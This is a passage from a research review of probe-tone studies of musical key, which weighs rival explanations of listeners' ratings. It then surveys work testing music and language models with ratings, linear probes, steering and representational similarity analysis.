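Listeners could also rate tones by how often they occurred in the passage. This is a more direct threat to treating the ratings as a measure of key, because it needs no long-term memory. *Online Detection of Tonal Pop-Out in Modulating Contexts* (Janata, Birk and colleagues, 2003) cites an experiment by Oram and Cuddy that used melodies with an unusual mix of tones. Listeners gave higher ratings to the tones that had occurred more often in the melody.

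In 1989, David Butler argued that such counting could explain Krumhansl and Kessler's results. Milne and colleagues reconstruct the count. The tonic chord and the three major cadences contain ten chords in total. In C major, those chords include C six times, D four times and C♯ not at all. The correlation of .84 in the table comes from the counts for major and minor contexts together.

Krumhansl replied that no listener could have made this count. Listeners heard each context in its own block of trials, and short-term memory typically fades within 20 seconds. When Milne and colleagues applied the count to each context separately, the average correlation dropped to .74. The ten chords also contain G seven times and C only six, but listeners rated C well above G. If the count explains anything, it is probably because the ten chords are a small sample of the chords that listeners know from other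 music.

### Order and rhythm

Butler also objected that a fixed list of twelve values leaves out the order of the tones. He proposed that listeners recognise a key from the intervals between tones, a theory he called intervallic rivalry. For example, C major and F♯ major are the only major scales that contain both F and B, so hearing these tones together is a strong clue to the key. Yet B's rating in C major is barely higher than that of F♯, which is outside the scale.

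According to Milne and colleagues, Temperley found that key-finding algorithms identify keys more accurately when the profile has higher values for the fourth and seventh tones of the scale (F and B in C major). So how well a tone fits a key is not quite the same as how much it helps a listener identify that key.

Order and rhythm also affect listeners' ratings. In *Perceiving Musical Stability*, Bigand (1997) found that the stability of tones in unaccompanied melodies depended on rhythm, leaps in pitch and changes of direction as well as on the key. An explanation based on listeners' exposure to music can include order too. Pearce and Wiggins (2006) developed a computer model of melodic expectation that learns statistical regularities from existing music, and tested it against listeners' responses to increasingly complex melodies.

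An experiment with Bach chorales supports the same conclusion. Listeners with and without training in music theory rated the twelve tones after hearing simplified excerpts in four-part harmony. Four excerpts stayed in one key, and eight moved one or two steps round the circle of fifths. Moves in the direction that leads from C major to F major shifted the ratings towards the new key more clearly than equally large moves in the opposite direction, which leads from C major to G major. The templates can't explain this difference, because they place F major and G major equally close to C major. A regression analysis also found that the ratings depended on more than how often each tone occurred in the excerpt.

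Butler's objection is therefore more damaging to the templates, and to algorithms that use tallies, than to the ratings. Listeners hear the passage in order before they rate, so a profile can reflect that order even though it describes a single moment.

### What other tasks find

If the ratings reveal a hierarchy that listeners use, it should also show up when nobody asks for a rating. Janata and colleagues tested this with a melody lasting nearly eight minutes that passed through all 24 keys. It contained 96 test tones of the same pitch, four in each key. Forty students, who did not know about the test tones, pressed a key whenever they heard a note that sounded wrong. They tended to notice the test tone when it was outside the current scale and to miss it when it was one of the key's stable tones. This pattern matched the earlier probe-tone profiles. But Janata and colleagues acknowledge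 that short-term memory could also explain it, since a tone outside the scale has also rarely occurred in the last few seconds.

Reaction times rank tones differently from ratings. Janata and Reisberg (1988), as summarised by Janata and colleagues, timed people as they decided whether a probe tone fitted the context. People were fastest for tones such as the tonic and the fifth, slower for tones outside the scale, and slowest for the other tones of the scale. This is probably because people decide clear cases quickly, whether the answer is yes or no. If a researcher treated speed as a measure of fit, F♯ would seem to fit C major better than D does. Ratings and reaction times may draw on the same knowledge, but they aren't interchangeable.

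The probe tone is also the last note listeners hear, so they may rate how well it ends the passage even when asked how well it fits. Krumhansl and Shepard explicitly asked how well the tone completed the scale. This might help explain B's low rating, since B belongs to C major but makes a poor last note. Researchers studying reaction times ran into the same issue. A US research grant summary on Grantome, a website about research funding, describes a model that combined sensory information with learned knowledge of keys to predict responses to more than 300 musical stimuli. The researchers found they also had to add a stage for "closure".

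### When there is a right answer

A rating of fit has no right answer, so the experimenter can't tell listeners whether they are correct. Fagan, Wright and Chubb argue in *Exploring the Dimensions of Human Sensitivity to Musical Tonality* that such ratings therefore show what a listener means by "fits well". When a task does allow feedback, listeners can adopt any strategy that works, so researchers learn what differences they are able to hear.

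Their own stimuli were "tone scrambles", random sequences of 26 pure tones played at about 15 per second. G was the tonic. In the major-minor task, a scramble counted as major if it contained more Bs and Es than B♭s and E♭s. After each answer, the screen showed "Correct" or "Incorrect". Six listeners each classified at least 2,300 scrambles, in blocks of 46. Two of them also did a task that paired the same four tones differently, B with E♭ and B♭ with E. In that task, the two kinds of scramble differed by a comparable physical amount, but the difference no longer matched the one between major and minor.

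The altered task was much harder. If listeners could freely count whichever tones they needed, the two tasks should have been about equally difficult. This suggests that their hearing is better suited to the difference between major and minor than to an arbitrary difference of similar size, although only two people did both tasks. Fagan and colleagues also found that the last tone had more influence than earlier ones, and that its influence was of a different kind, especially in the major-minor task. When the last tone was the tonic, listeners became more sensitive to all the other tones in the scramble. A probe tone always comes last, so ratings of it may not show how the same tone works in the middle of a passage.

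### Keys that nobody played

Acoustic similarity and counting can affect ratings only when the listener hears a context. In another pair of experiments, listeners had to imagine the context. Twenty-four people with at least five years of musical training saw a position in the scale, such as the fifth, and then heard a single tone. They had to imagine the major key in which the tone had that position. When they were ready, they started a probe tone and rated how well it fitted the imagined key.

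After the experimenters shifted all the ratings to A major, the average profile correlated .88 with the 1982 template for A major and only .23 with the one for A minor. Half of the participants always heard the same A first and learned which key to imagine only from the instruction. The experimenters found no significant difference between them and the others, who imagined A major every time. The same A led to different profiles depending on the instruction, which sound alone can't explain.

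However, the ratings did not correlate significantly with the template for the imagined key when the first tone was the sixth or seventh of the scale. Minor keys were even harder. The average profile of fifteen other musicians correlated .79 with the intended A minor but also .66 with A major, and the average correlation between different people's ratings was only .11.

Listeners could also have produced these ratings without imagining a key. The participants in the first experiment had studied music theory for nearly four years on average, so they could have worked out which tones belonged to the key and rated those tones highly. Craig Sapp's hand-made template, which has three values, shows that this would take very little knowledge.

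Formal theory is an unlikely source of the ratings, because listeners without training in it gave much the same ratings as trained listeners in the chorale experiment. But both groups heard real music, so similarity and short-term memory could have influenced them. The imagery experiments rule out the sound of the context as the only source of the ratings. A stronger test would be to have untrained listeners imagine a key, if someone could find a way to tell them which one to imagine.

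### Training and age

Musical training made a large difference in the 1979 experiment and little or none in the chorale experiment. This may be because a few chords establish a key more firmly than a bare scale does, so listeners have less reason to judge tones by their distance in pitch. Janata and colleagues report that the basic features of the profile are generally similar across groups, but that the differences between tones are usually larger in musicians than in non-musicians, and in adults than in children.

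Mütze and colleagues reviewed forty years of research on children, combining 60 comparisons between younger and older participants from 16 studies of 1,287 people. The older groups were more sensitive to the tonal hierarchy by 0.57 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.37 to 0.77). They also reanalysed Krumhansl and Keil's data and concluded that sensitivity continues to develop into adulthood, contrary to theories that it is complete by age seven or nine.

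The age at which children seem to know the hierarchy depends on the test. In a study of Japanese children, explicit judgements showed knowledge of the Western scale at age seven but did not show knowledge of the tonic until thirteen. Other researchers tested children indirectly by asking about something else, such as the tone colour of the last note, and checking whether they answered faster when that note fitted the key. Six- and seven-year-olds already responded to the tonic in these tasks. Children may therefore have knowledge that they can't yet express in a rating.

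Mütze and colleagues warn that no one has tested statistically whether the methods used to measure the internal hierarchy (ratings, reaction times, composition and improvisation) all measure the same thing. Of the studies in the review, only one reported standard checks on the quality of its measurements.

### What has to be ruled out

The rival explanations all apply to some extent, so the useful question is whether the key explains anything that they don't. Let *n*(*i*) be the number of times tone *i* occurs in the passage, *s*(*i*) its acoustic similarity to the passage, and *t<sub>k</sub>*(*i*) the template's value for the tone in key *k*. A researcher can then fit the ratings *p*(*i*) with all three:

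$$p(i) = a + b\,t_k(i) + c\,n(i) + d\,s(i) + \varepsilon(i)$$

Here *a* is a constant and *ε*(*i*) is the unexplained part of the rating. The ratings are evidence that the key influences them only if *b* is clearly above zero when the other terms are included. Hearne and colleagues used a similar regression.

In an ordinary passage in C major, the three predictors are so closely correlated that twelve ratings can't separate their effects, so researchers have to choose passages in which the predictors differ. For example, a researcher could play the same tones equally often in two orders that suggest different keys, ending both with the same few tones. The tone counts would be identical and a fading memory would contain nearly the same sounds, so a difference between the profiles would have to come from how the listener interpreted the order. A test of a language model needs a similar control,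 because the model's ratings might reflect only the words in the prompt.

The profile should also stay roughly the same when listeners are asked a different question, such as how well a tone "continues" the music instead of how well it "fits." Otherwise the ratings may reflect how well a tone ends the music as much as how well it fits the key. The profile should also appear in ratings from listeners who don't know enough music theory to work out the answer.

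Even a profile that passes these tests would show only that the listener inferred a key from this passage. To show a hierarchy in long-term memory, the ratings must also differ from the acoustic predictions in the direction of the music the listener grew up with. Hearne and colleagues' results for familiar scales provide such evidence.

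## What happens when models of music are given the test?

A neural network trained on music is the easiest kind of model to test with probe tones. The latent state is still a musical key, so the contexts, the twelve tones and the 1982 templates need no changes. Researchers only need a way to get a rating from a network that can't answer questions.

### Predictions in place of ratings

In *From Bach to the Beatles*, Carlos Cancino-Chacón, Maarten Grachten and Kat Agres tested recurrent neural networks with Krumhansl and Kessler's experiment. These networks take in a sequence step by step, updating an internal state at each step. The researchers cut recordings into short slices, described each slice by the strength of 334 frequencies, and trained the networks to predict the next slice. They trained some networks on a piano recording of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, shifted to twelve pitch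 levels, and others on 179 Beatles songs.

While a note is held, consecutive slices are very similar, so a network could do well by predicting that every sound will continue. In a probe-tone test, such a network would just favour the tones of the last chord. The researchers guarded against this by making errors count a thousand times less at steps where the sound hardly changed.

For the test itself, they played the networks the 1982 contexts in all twelve keys, using the same kind of octave-spaced tones. At the end of a context, the network has a prediction for the next slice. The researchers compared this prediction with the spectrum of each probe tone using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a distribution *Q* differs from a distribution *P*:

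$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are identical. A small divergence means that the network expected something like the probe tone, so it corresponds to a high rating. The researchers averaged the results over the twelve keys and correlated them with the listeners' profiles:

| Source of the twelve numbers | Correlation with listeners' major profile | Correlation with listeners' minor profile |
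|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on Bach | .915 | .940 |
| Best network trained on the Beatles | .900 | .885 |
| Benchmark: 1 for tones of the tonic chord, 0 for the rest | .834 | .889 |

The last row shows the benchmark that Milne and colleagues used, applied to each profile separately. Both networks beat it in major, but only the Bach network does in minor. In major, both networks fall slightly short of Craig Sapp's hand-made template (.93). The networks' profiles have the right overall shape, but correlations of about .9 can't show that the networks learned the finer differences between tones.

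The researchers also trained networks on the same recordings with the slices of each piece shuffled. Shuffling preserves how much each tone sounds in a piece but destroys the chord progression. For Bach, it made the networks' predictions less accurate and their profiles less like the listeners'. For the Beatles, it made less difference, so those networks may have needed little more than the mix of tones in each song.

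Networks that predicted music accurately all had profiles like the listeners', but so did some that predicted it poorly. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues conclude that to predict music accurately, a network must learn tonal structure as well as other aspects of music, such as how individual voices move. A network can therefore produce a profile like the listeners' even if it has learned rather little about music.

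These networks' "ratings" are the counterpart of a language model's token probabilities. Nobody prompted the networks for a rating, so the result is not evidence about the ratings a language model gives when asked. The researchers left the study of the networks' internal representations to future work.

### Reading a key from activations

Adi Silberschein, Megan Wei and Tamar Rott Shaham studied such representations in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*. Their model, Aria, has the same kind of architecture as the Llama language models, but its tokens give the pitch, start time and length of notes. The researchers gave it Bach chorales, recorded its hidden state at the end of each bar, and trained linear probes at every layer.

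The linear probes for mode (major or minor) were most accurate around layers 8 and 9, at 82.1%. The probes for key did poorly until about layer 10, after which their accuracy rose to 65.5%. Random guessing would get mode right 50% of the time, but the researchers note that the classes may be unequal in size. They found 184 suitable cadences in major chorales and only 91 in minor ones. If the bars divide in the same proportion, always answering "major" would be correct about two-thirds of the time. The result for key is more secure, since no single key is likely to account for close to 65% of the bars.

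Earlier researchers had also found musical knowledge in activations. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024), Wei, Freeman and colleagues trained classifiers to identify notes, scales and chords from the activations of Jukebox and MusicGen, two models that generate audio. They used synthetic clips that varied one feature at a time, because in real music a classifier can rely on other features that occur alongside the one being tested.

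Silberschein and colleagues went further by changing the activations. They studied a common phrase ending, which in C major is a G chord (G, B, D) followed by a C chord. They cut each chorale off after the first of these chords and let Aria continue. In major chorales, Aria went on to the tonic chord 87.5% of the time. When the researchers lowered one note of the last chord by a semitone (B to B♭ in this example), the figure fell to 51.4%. They then ran the original version again, but replaced the hidden state of its last token with the one from the altered version. From about layer 6 onwards, replacing the hidden state at later layers moved Aria's continuation closer to the one it gave for the altered version.

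To steer the model towards another key, the researchers took the difference between a linear probe's weights for the two keys and added a multiple of it to the hidden states in layers 11 to 15. Without steering, 81% of continuations in major chorales went to the tonic chord. With steering towards the parallel minor (C minor for a chorale in C major), 57% went to the tonic chord of the new key. With steering towards the relative minor (A minor for a chorale in C major), 32% did. The steered results may be best cases, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the largest effect.

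Steering with a direction for mode in general reduced the number of tonic endings from 110 to 58, but the other continuations were scattered over many chords. The key directions moved continuations towards a chord expected in the target key, which suggests that Aria uses something like a key when it continues a piece. But the experiment measured only one chord at a time. A probe-tone version would compare the probabilities of all twelve tones before and after steering.

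### Aria's keys and the listeners' map

On the torus of keys, C major lies near both its relative minor, A minor, and its parallel minor, C minor, but its profile is more like A minor's. Aria also seems to represent a key as closer to its relative than to its parallel, since most of the linear probe's errors confused relative pairs such as C major and A minor. When Silberschein and colleagues trained a new linear probe with each relative pair as one class, accuracy rose to 83.4%. Grouping keys by tonic instead, so that C major and C minor formed one class, left it at 65.3%.

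The order is the same as for listeners, but the contrast is sharper. This might be because the linear probe's errors mainly follow the scale, while listeners also give weight to a shared tonic. C major shares all seven tones with A natural minor, but only four with C natural minor.

One would also expect these errors from counting tones, since the Krumhansl-Schmuckler algorithm, which only adds up tones, confuses relative keys too. A classifier trained on the tone counts of each bar would therefore be a good baseline for Aria. The labels may also add to the confusion. The linear probe had to name the key of the whole chorale from the hidden state at the end of a bar, but a chorale in A minor can spend several bars in C major, so some of the answers counted as errors could be correct for the music at that point.

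Confusion also doesn't measure distance directly. A linear probe can use any direction that separates two keys, so it may easily distinguish keys whose hidden states are otherwise similar. Relative and parallel pairs are also only a small part of the listeners' map. A fuller comparison would use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to correlate the distances between keys in Aria with those between the 1982 templates, across all 153 pairs of the 18 keys in the chorales.

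Steering Aria to the parallel minor took a smaller push than steering it to the relative minor, and changing a single layer was enough. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between relative keys in Aria's representations. But the prompts may also have made the parallel minor easier to reach, because a G chord leads to C minor almost as naturally as to C major, while the chord that normally leads to A minor is E major.

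### A circle of fifths without a passage

Much simpler models can also have a map of keys. Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (*Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, 2026) used a skip-gram model on chord sequences from Beethoven's piano sonatas and Beatles songs. The model learned one vector for each of the 24 major and minor chords by predicting which chords occur near it. Before training, the researchers moved each sequence to all twelve keys. When they applied multidimensional scaling (MDS) to the vectors from the Beethoven data, both the major and the minor chords lay in the exact order of the circle of fifths.

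Shuffling the chords within each sequence left this order intact and preserved most of the separation between keys, but shuffling them across the whole collection largely destroyed that separation. The map therefore depends mostly on which chords occur in the same piece. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation, deriving the circle of fifths in chord vectors for Bach from chord statistics that are the same in every key. Some of the regularity in the listeners' map comes from a similar symmetry.

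Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also steered chords from one key toward another. They took chords that belonged to the first key but not the second, and added to each chord's vector a multiple of the difference between the two keys' average vectors. In the Beethoven model, the chord nearest to the resulting vector belonged to the second key 63% of the time.

Yet this model never infers the key of a passage. Its vector for the C major chord is the same whether the chord follows G major or F♯ major. A circle of fifths in a model may therefore reflect what the model has learned about chords in general, without any latent state that represents the current key. The better evidence for such a state in Aria is that the key can be read from its hidden states partway through a piece, and that changing those states changes what comes next.

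### The pitch helix

*Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pitch helix in the activations of Jukebox and MusicGen, whereas the helix described earlier came from GPT-3's answers.

They played each model 36 notes, covering three octaves, on each of 92 synthesised instruments. For every layer, they averaged the hidden states over the length of each note and found the five directions in which the averages varied most. They then fitted a helix to every combination of three directions and kept the best fit. Their score, helicality, is the inverse of the mean squared error, so a higher score means a closer fit. Random points scored 0.371. Jukebox averaged 2.28 across the instruments and MusicGen 1.16, and every instrument scored higher than the random points.

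The random points are a weak baseline, though, because almost any smooth change with pitch should fit a helix better than they do. A pure tone scored 0.619 in Jukebox, well above 0.371, yet Yagi and colleagues describe signals without harmonics as forming no helix. The helix also varied by instrument, making one turn per octave with a Hammond organ, as octave equivalence requires, but two with an electric guitar, which puts C at the same angle as F♯.

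In tests with artificial sounds, components at octaves of the basic frequency made the helix clearer, and most others, including the third and fifth harmonics, made it less clear. The clearest helix came from a sound made only of components an octave apart. Krumhansl and Kessler's probe tones were built in much the same way, so a test that used them might make octave equivalence look stronger in these models than it is for ordinary instruments.

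The notes had no musical context, so the models had no key to infer. A pitch helix is evidence of octave equivalence, which the probe-tone method assumes, but not of a tonal hierarchy.

### Key tests in music benchmarks

Models that accept both audio and text can answer questions about music, so researchers could ask them for ratings. *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) tested four of these models and 200 people on ten listening tasks, two of which concern key. The results below show the percentage of correct answers when the models received the same instructions as the human participants, with some changes for Audio Flamingo 3.

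| | Detecting an out-of-key note | Detecting a change of key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| All listeners | 74.2 | 64.6 |
| Six expert musicians | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro could have earned its perfect score without a sense of key. In that task, the model hears two clips and answers either that they are the same or that there is an out-of-key note, so it only has to notice a difference. The other task is a better test because it uses a single clip, although a model could still succeed by noticing that new tones have appeared.

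When Carone and colleagues also had the models explain their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected changes of key with 81.7% accuracy. But in the 27 trials where its explanation specified how the key had changed, it was wrong by about three steps of the scale on average and exactly right only once. It might have represented the new key without being able to name it, or it might only have detected a change. Probe-tone ratings before and after the change could help to distinguish these possibilities, because they don't require the model to name a key, but the benchmark didn't include any.

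Newer models do better on musical questions, especially when they are given the music as notes rather than audio. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages, with each passage given either as audio or as a list of notes in text. GPT-6 Astra answered 93.2% correctly from the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result from audio, 80.4%, but it also answered 63.6% correctly with no music at all. Random guessing would give 25%. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone and Ripollés, 2025) had already found a similar gap between notes and audio.

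A probe-tone test of a language model should therefore probably start with notes as text, because a poor profile from audio might only mean that the model misidentified the chords. But open-weight models, whose activations researchers can inspect, are among the weaker ones. Giving them the audio raised their accuracy by at most six percentage points. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight text model, the notes as text raised its accuracy by only 3.6 points when it answered directly, compared with 26.4 when it reasoned in writing first.

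A model that reasons in writing during a probe-tone test could work out the key, name it, and then rate each tone by its place in the scale. Its ratings would match the template, but the researcher would learn nothing from them that was not already in the written reasoning. Listeners trained in music theory could have used the same method when they had to imagine a key.

In *MEX*, Bjare, Bouquillard and colleagues (2026) offer four tasks for testing models that predict music from audio. Most of the tasks use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what came next, and entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction was. The tasks check whether these measures fall when a section repeats, peak at the boundaries between sections, agree with an established model of melody, and help to predict listeners' brain responses. Correlations with the melody model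 ranged from .37 to .62 for individual instruments. Surprisal slightly improved the predictions of brain responses for both models tested.

None of the four tasks is a probe-tone test or a test of key. They score the music that follows a context, while a probe-tone test covers twelve tones that might follow it. Researchers could add such a test without questioning the models, by appending each of the twelve tones to the same context and recording its surprisal. Bjare and colleagues suggest tasks in which people supply continuations or continuously rate tension and surprise, which would bring human judgements closer to the models' predictions.

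### Ratings and activations from one model

No published study appears to have collected both probe-tone ratings and activations from the same music model. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues obtained full profiles but did not analyse the activations. Silberschein and colleagues analysed activations and continuations but obtained no profiles. It is therefore unknown whether a model's profile and a linear probe for key go wrong on the same passages.

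Research on other sounds gives a reason to expect differences. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Omni's video captions with words decoded from its hidden states for the audio. The decoded words scored 61.4% for recognising the sounds, but the captions were faithful to the audio only 23% of the time on clips that the researchers had altered for the test. The model evidently represented many sounds that it left out of its captions.

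*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of intonation in speech, separates two reasons for a wrong answer. The model may represent the wrong category, or it may represent the right one and fail to use it. A flat probe-tone profile could likewise mean that the model missed the key, or that it represented the key but didn't use it in its ratings. To tell which, researchers would need to look for the key in the model's activations for the same passages.

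## Does structure recovered from a model's answers match the structure inside it?

No published study appears to have compared a language model's ratings with its activations after a context, as a probe-tone test would require. But researchers have made maps of colours, tones, words and numbers from models' answers, and similar maps from activations. A few have done both with the same model, which gives some idea of how closely the structure in its answers matches the structure in its activations.

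### Maps made from answers

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) recovered the pitch helix from GPT-3's answers in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They described pairs of stimuli in text and had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For colours, for example, they used the hex codes that web designers use. They included three human ratings as examples in every prompt and averaged ten answers for each pair.

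The ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. The best model reached .92 for pitch, .89 for loudness and for colour, .57 for consonants, .54 for taste and .42 for timbre. The pitch correlation is about the same as the correlation between two halves of the human raters (.90). The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them, but the data for the other domains were already in the literature.

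Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turned the colour ratings into the familiar colour wheel. For pitch, similarity fell as tones moved apart but jumped at 12 semitones, which coils the map into a helix. The helix gets some of its regularity from averaging. Before making the map, the researchers averaged the similarities of all pairs of tones the same interval apart, so C and E ended up exactly as similar as D and F♯. Krumhansl and Kessler's map of the keys gained some of its regularity in much the same way.

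When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it mentioned octaves, frequency ratios and harmonic relations. It might have worked out the ratings from facts about music in its training text. In that case, the helix in its ratings would show that the model has learned those facts, but its activations for the tones might not form a helix.

### Agreement on ratings and agreement on structure

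A map shows how items relate, and a model can rate items much as people do while relating them differently. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had twenty people and five models rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten qualities, such as animacy, emotion and space. Each model rated one word at a time and did the task five times. Correlations between repeats ranged from .75 to .89 across models.

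The models' ratings of each quality correlated significantly with people's, except for GPT-3.5's ratings of causality. The researchers then compared the ten qualities with one another, counting two as similar if the same words scored highly on both. Animacy was the least similar to the other qualities in the models' ratings, whereas space was the least similar in people's.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, put numbers on both kinds of agreement. People and models answered 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes and slang, on a scale from 1 to 10. To compare ratings, the researchers averaged the sentences of each type and correlated the averages for the 40 questions. To compare structure, they calculated the distance between every two sentences *a* and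 *b* from their ratings *r<sub>q</sub>* on each question *q*, and correlated the models' distances with people's:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{40}\left(r_q(a)-r_q(b)\right)^2}$$

They ran the test with two prompts. The second also told the models to stay within the scale and to justify each rating in a sentence.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Structure, first prompt | Structure, second prompt |
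|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .74 | .76 | .63 | .64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .68 | .71 | .61 | .65 |
| Mistral-7B | .68 | .69 | .49 | .49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .31 | .30 | .49 | .19 |

Gemma and Mistral agreed with people's ratings about equally well, but Gemma came closer to people's structure. Changing the prompt hardly affected Llama's agreement on ratings, but its agreement on structure fell from .49 to .19, a drop that a researcher checking only the ratings would have missed.

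The formula shows one way the two measures can differ. If a model rates every sentence two points too high for sarcasm and two points too low for loudness, its ratings will agree less well with people's, but the errors cancel in the subtraction, so the distances are still correct. Noise can also make the measures differ, because the structure measure uses single sentences while the other uses averages. A lower figure for structure is therefore weak evidence of a deeper disagreement.

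Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar outputs may arise from different underlying representations. That may be true, but both of their measures come from ratings, and they did not examine activations.

### The same domains in the activations

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for maps of colour, pitch, taste and emotion inside several small open-weight models. They gave each model short phrases, such as "The description of color given as" followed by a hex code, and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They used the differences between these hidden states to make a two-dimensional map for each layer, which they compared with a map based on human judgements.

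The models' internal structure matched people's weakly in the early layers, best in the intermediate layers and mostly less well again towards the end. Colours formed a clear wheel at the best layer. Emotion kept its structure through the later layers better than colour did, while the results for taste were noisy. In Qwen-3-4B, the colour structure recovered briefly in the later layers before fading again. Comparing a model's ratings only with its last layer could therefore miss structure that is clear in the intermediate layers.

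Pitch formed an arc, with no sign of the octave. This may not contradict the helix from GPT-3's answers, because the models were different and a helix needs three dimensions, while these maps had two. The arc may also reflect the order of the numbers rather than pitch, since the prompts gave tones as frequencies, such as 261.63 Hz.

The layer where probes work best also varies with the model, even for a simple distinction. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to tell 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 ordinary ones. The probes did best in the later layers of one small model but at the input layer of another.

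Singh and Chopra compared activations with human data and did not ask the models for ratings. Studies that compared a model's answers with its own activations have found mismatches in both directions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes usually agreed with experts better than the models' own scores did, so the activations contained information that the scores left out.

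However, clear structure in a model's answers does not guarantee equally clear structure in its hidden states. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested the theory that, in the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", so that the four words form a parallelogram. Models' answers to analogy questions fitted this pattern well when measured in GloVe, a set of word vectors built from text statistics, and answers that fitted more closely tended to get higher ratings from people. The same measurement in the models' own hidden states predicted those ratings much less well, with a regression coefficient of .094 at best, compared with .193 for GloVe. The parallelograms might still exist in some part of the hidden states that the measurement did not isolate.

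### Choosing among 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues made the largest direct comparison between models' answers and the same models' hidden states. They ran more than 17.5 million trials of two psychology tasks on eight open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

In the forced-choice task, a model was given a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 sets, so that every noun was a candidate for every other noun exactly once. In the free-association task, the model was given only the cue and produced five associated words, 126 times per cue. Both tasks yielded a little over 600 usable responses per cue.

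For each task, they made a table with a row for every cue and a column for every response, and gave less weight to responses that were common across cues. Two nouns counted as similar if their rows were similar. "Nurse" and "surgeon" would be similar if the model picked the same words for both, even if it never picked one as a response to the other.

For the hidden states, they put each noun into several kinds of text: a question about its meaning, the instructions for each task, and 50 ordinary sentences from the web. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to correlate the similarities from the answers with those from the hidden states, using 500,000 pairs of nouns. They did the same for several other sources of similarity. These are the averages over all models, layers and kinds of text:

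| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | .74 |
| The model's forced choices | .43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors | .20 |
| The model's free associations | .18 |
| BERT, an older language model | .11 |

So a model's choices reveal something about its internal structure, and far more than ordinary word vectors do. But with a correlation of .43, the two sets of similarities share only about 18% of their variation.

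The match also depends on the layer and on the text the model reads. When the text drew attention to the noun's meaning or gave the instructions for one of the tasks, forced choice matched the hidden states best about 30% of the way through the layers. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came about 72% of the way through and was weaker overall.

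### Why a fixed set of candidates helps

Forced choice did much better than free association although it produced no more responses. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to how the tables are structured. They compared the rows of two cues by cosine similarity, the measure that Milne and colleagues applied to sounds. A response adds to this similarity only if the model gave it to both cues. Suppose a model responds to "nurse" with "hospital" and "care", and to "surgeon" with "scalpel" and "operation". The similarity is then zero, even though the two nouns are related. With an open vocabulary, many pairs of cues share few or no responses, so their measured similarity depends on chance differences in wording. In forced choice, the model is offered the same nouns for every cue, so two rows can be compared across all their entries.

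Another of their measures suggests the same explanation. They took each noun's nearest neighbours in the hidden states and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours according to the answers. For the five nearest, the share was 20% with forced choice and 18% with free association. For the 200 nearest, the share with forced choice rose to 29%, while the share with free association was highest for the five nearest. A model's free associations therefore identify a word's closest neighbours almost as well as its choices do, but they contain little information about more distant ones. The advantage of forced choice was larger for abstract nouns, such as those for feelings, than for plants, animals and food.

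This supports the probe-tone method's practice of having listeners rate the same twelve tones after every context. If they instead sang whatever note came to mind, the profiles would have many gaps, and those for two contexts in the same key might have few notes in common.

However, Schiekiera and colleagues' models chose words from a list instead of rating them. A model choosing from a list can't favour every candidate. A model that rates items one at a time might give most of them a 5 or a 6, and noise could then hide the differences between them. But ratings can also capture more detail, because they distinguish seven levels of fit instead of two. Nobody has run the same comparison with ratings, so we don't know which of these effects matters more.

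### What all the models share

The highest correlation in the table above, .74, is between a model's hidden states and a cross-model consensus, which Schiekiera and colleagues calculated by averaging the hidden-state similarities of each pair of nouns over all layers of the other seven models. This consensus explains about three times as much of the variation in a model's hidden states as the model's own choices do. Averaging these similarities over seven open models would therefore map the nouns inside a closed model of this kind better than asking the closed model 1.6 million questions.

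The consensus is therefore a demanding baseline. One model's answers may match its hidden states only because all the models organise nouns in much the same way. To test whether the answers add anything, the researchers predicted hidden-state similarities for noun pairs left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained about 57% of the variation. Adding forced choice raised this share (*R*²) by .022 on average, and adding free association raised it by .002. The gain was much larger in a few cases, reaching .159 for Gemma-2-9B when the hidden states came from ordinary sentences.

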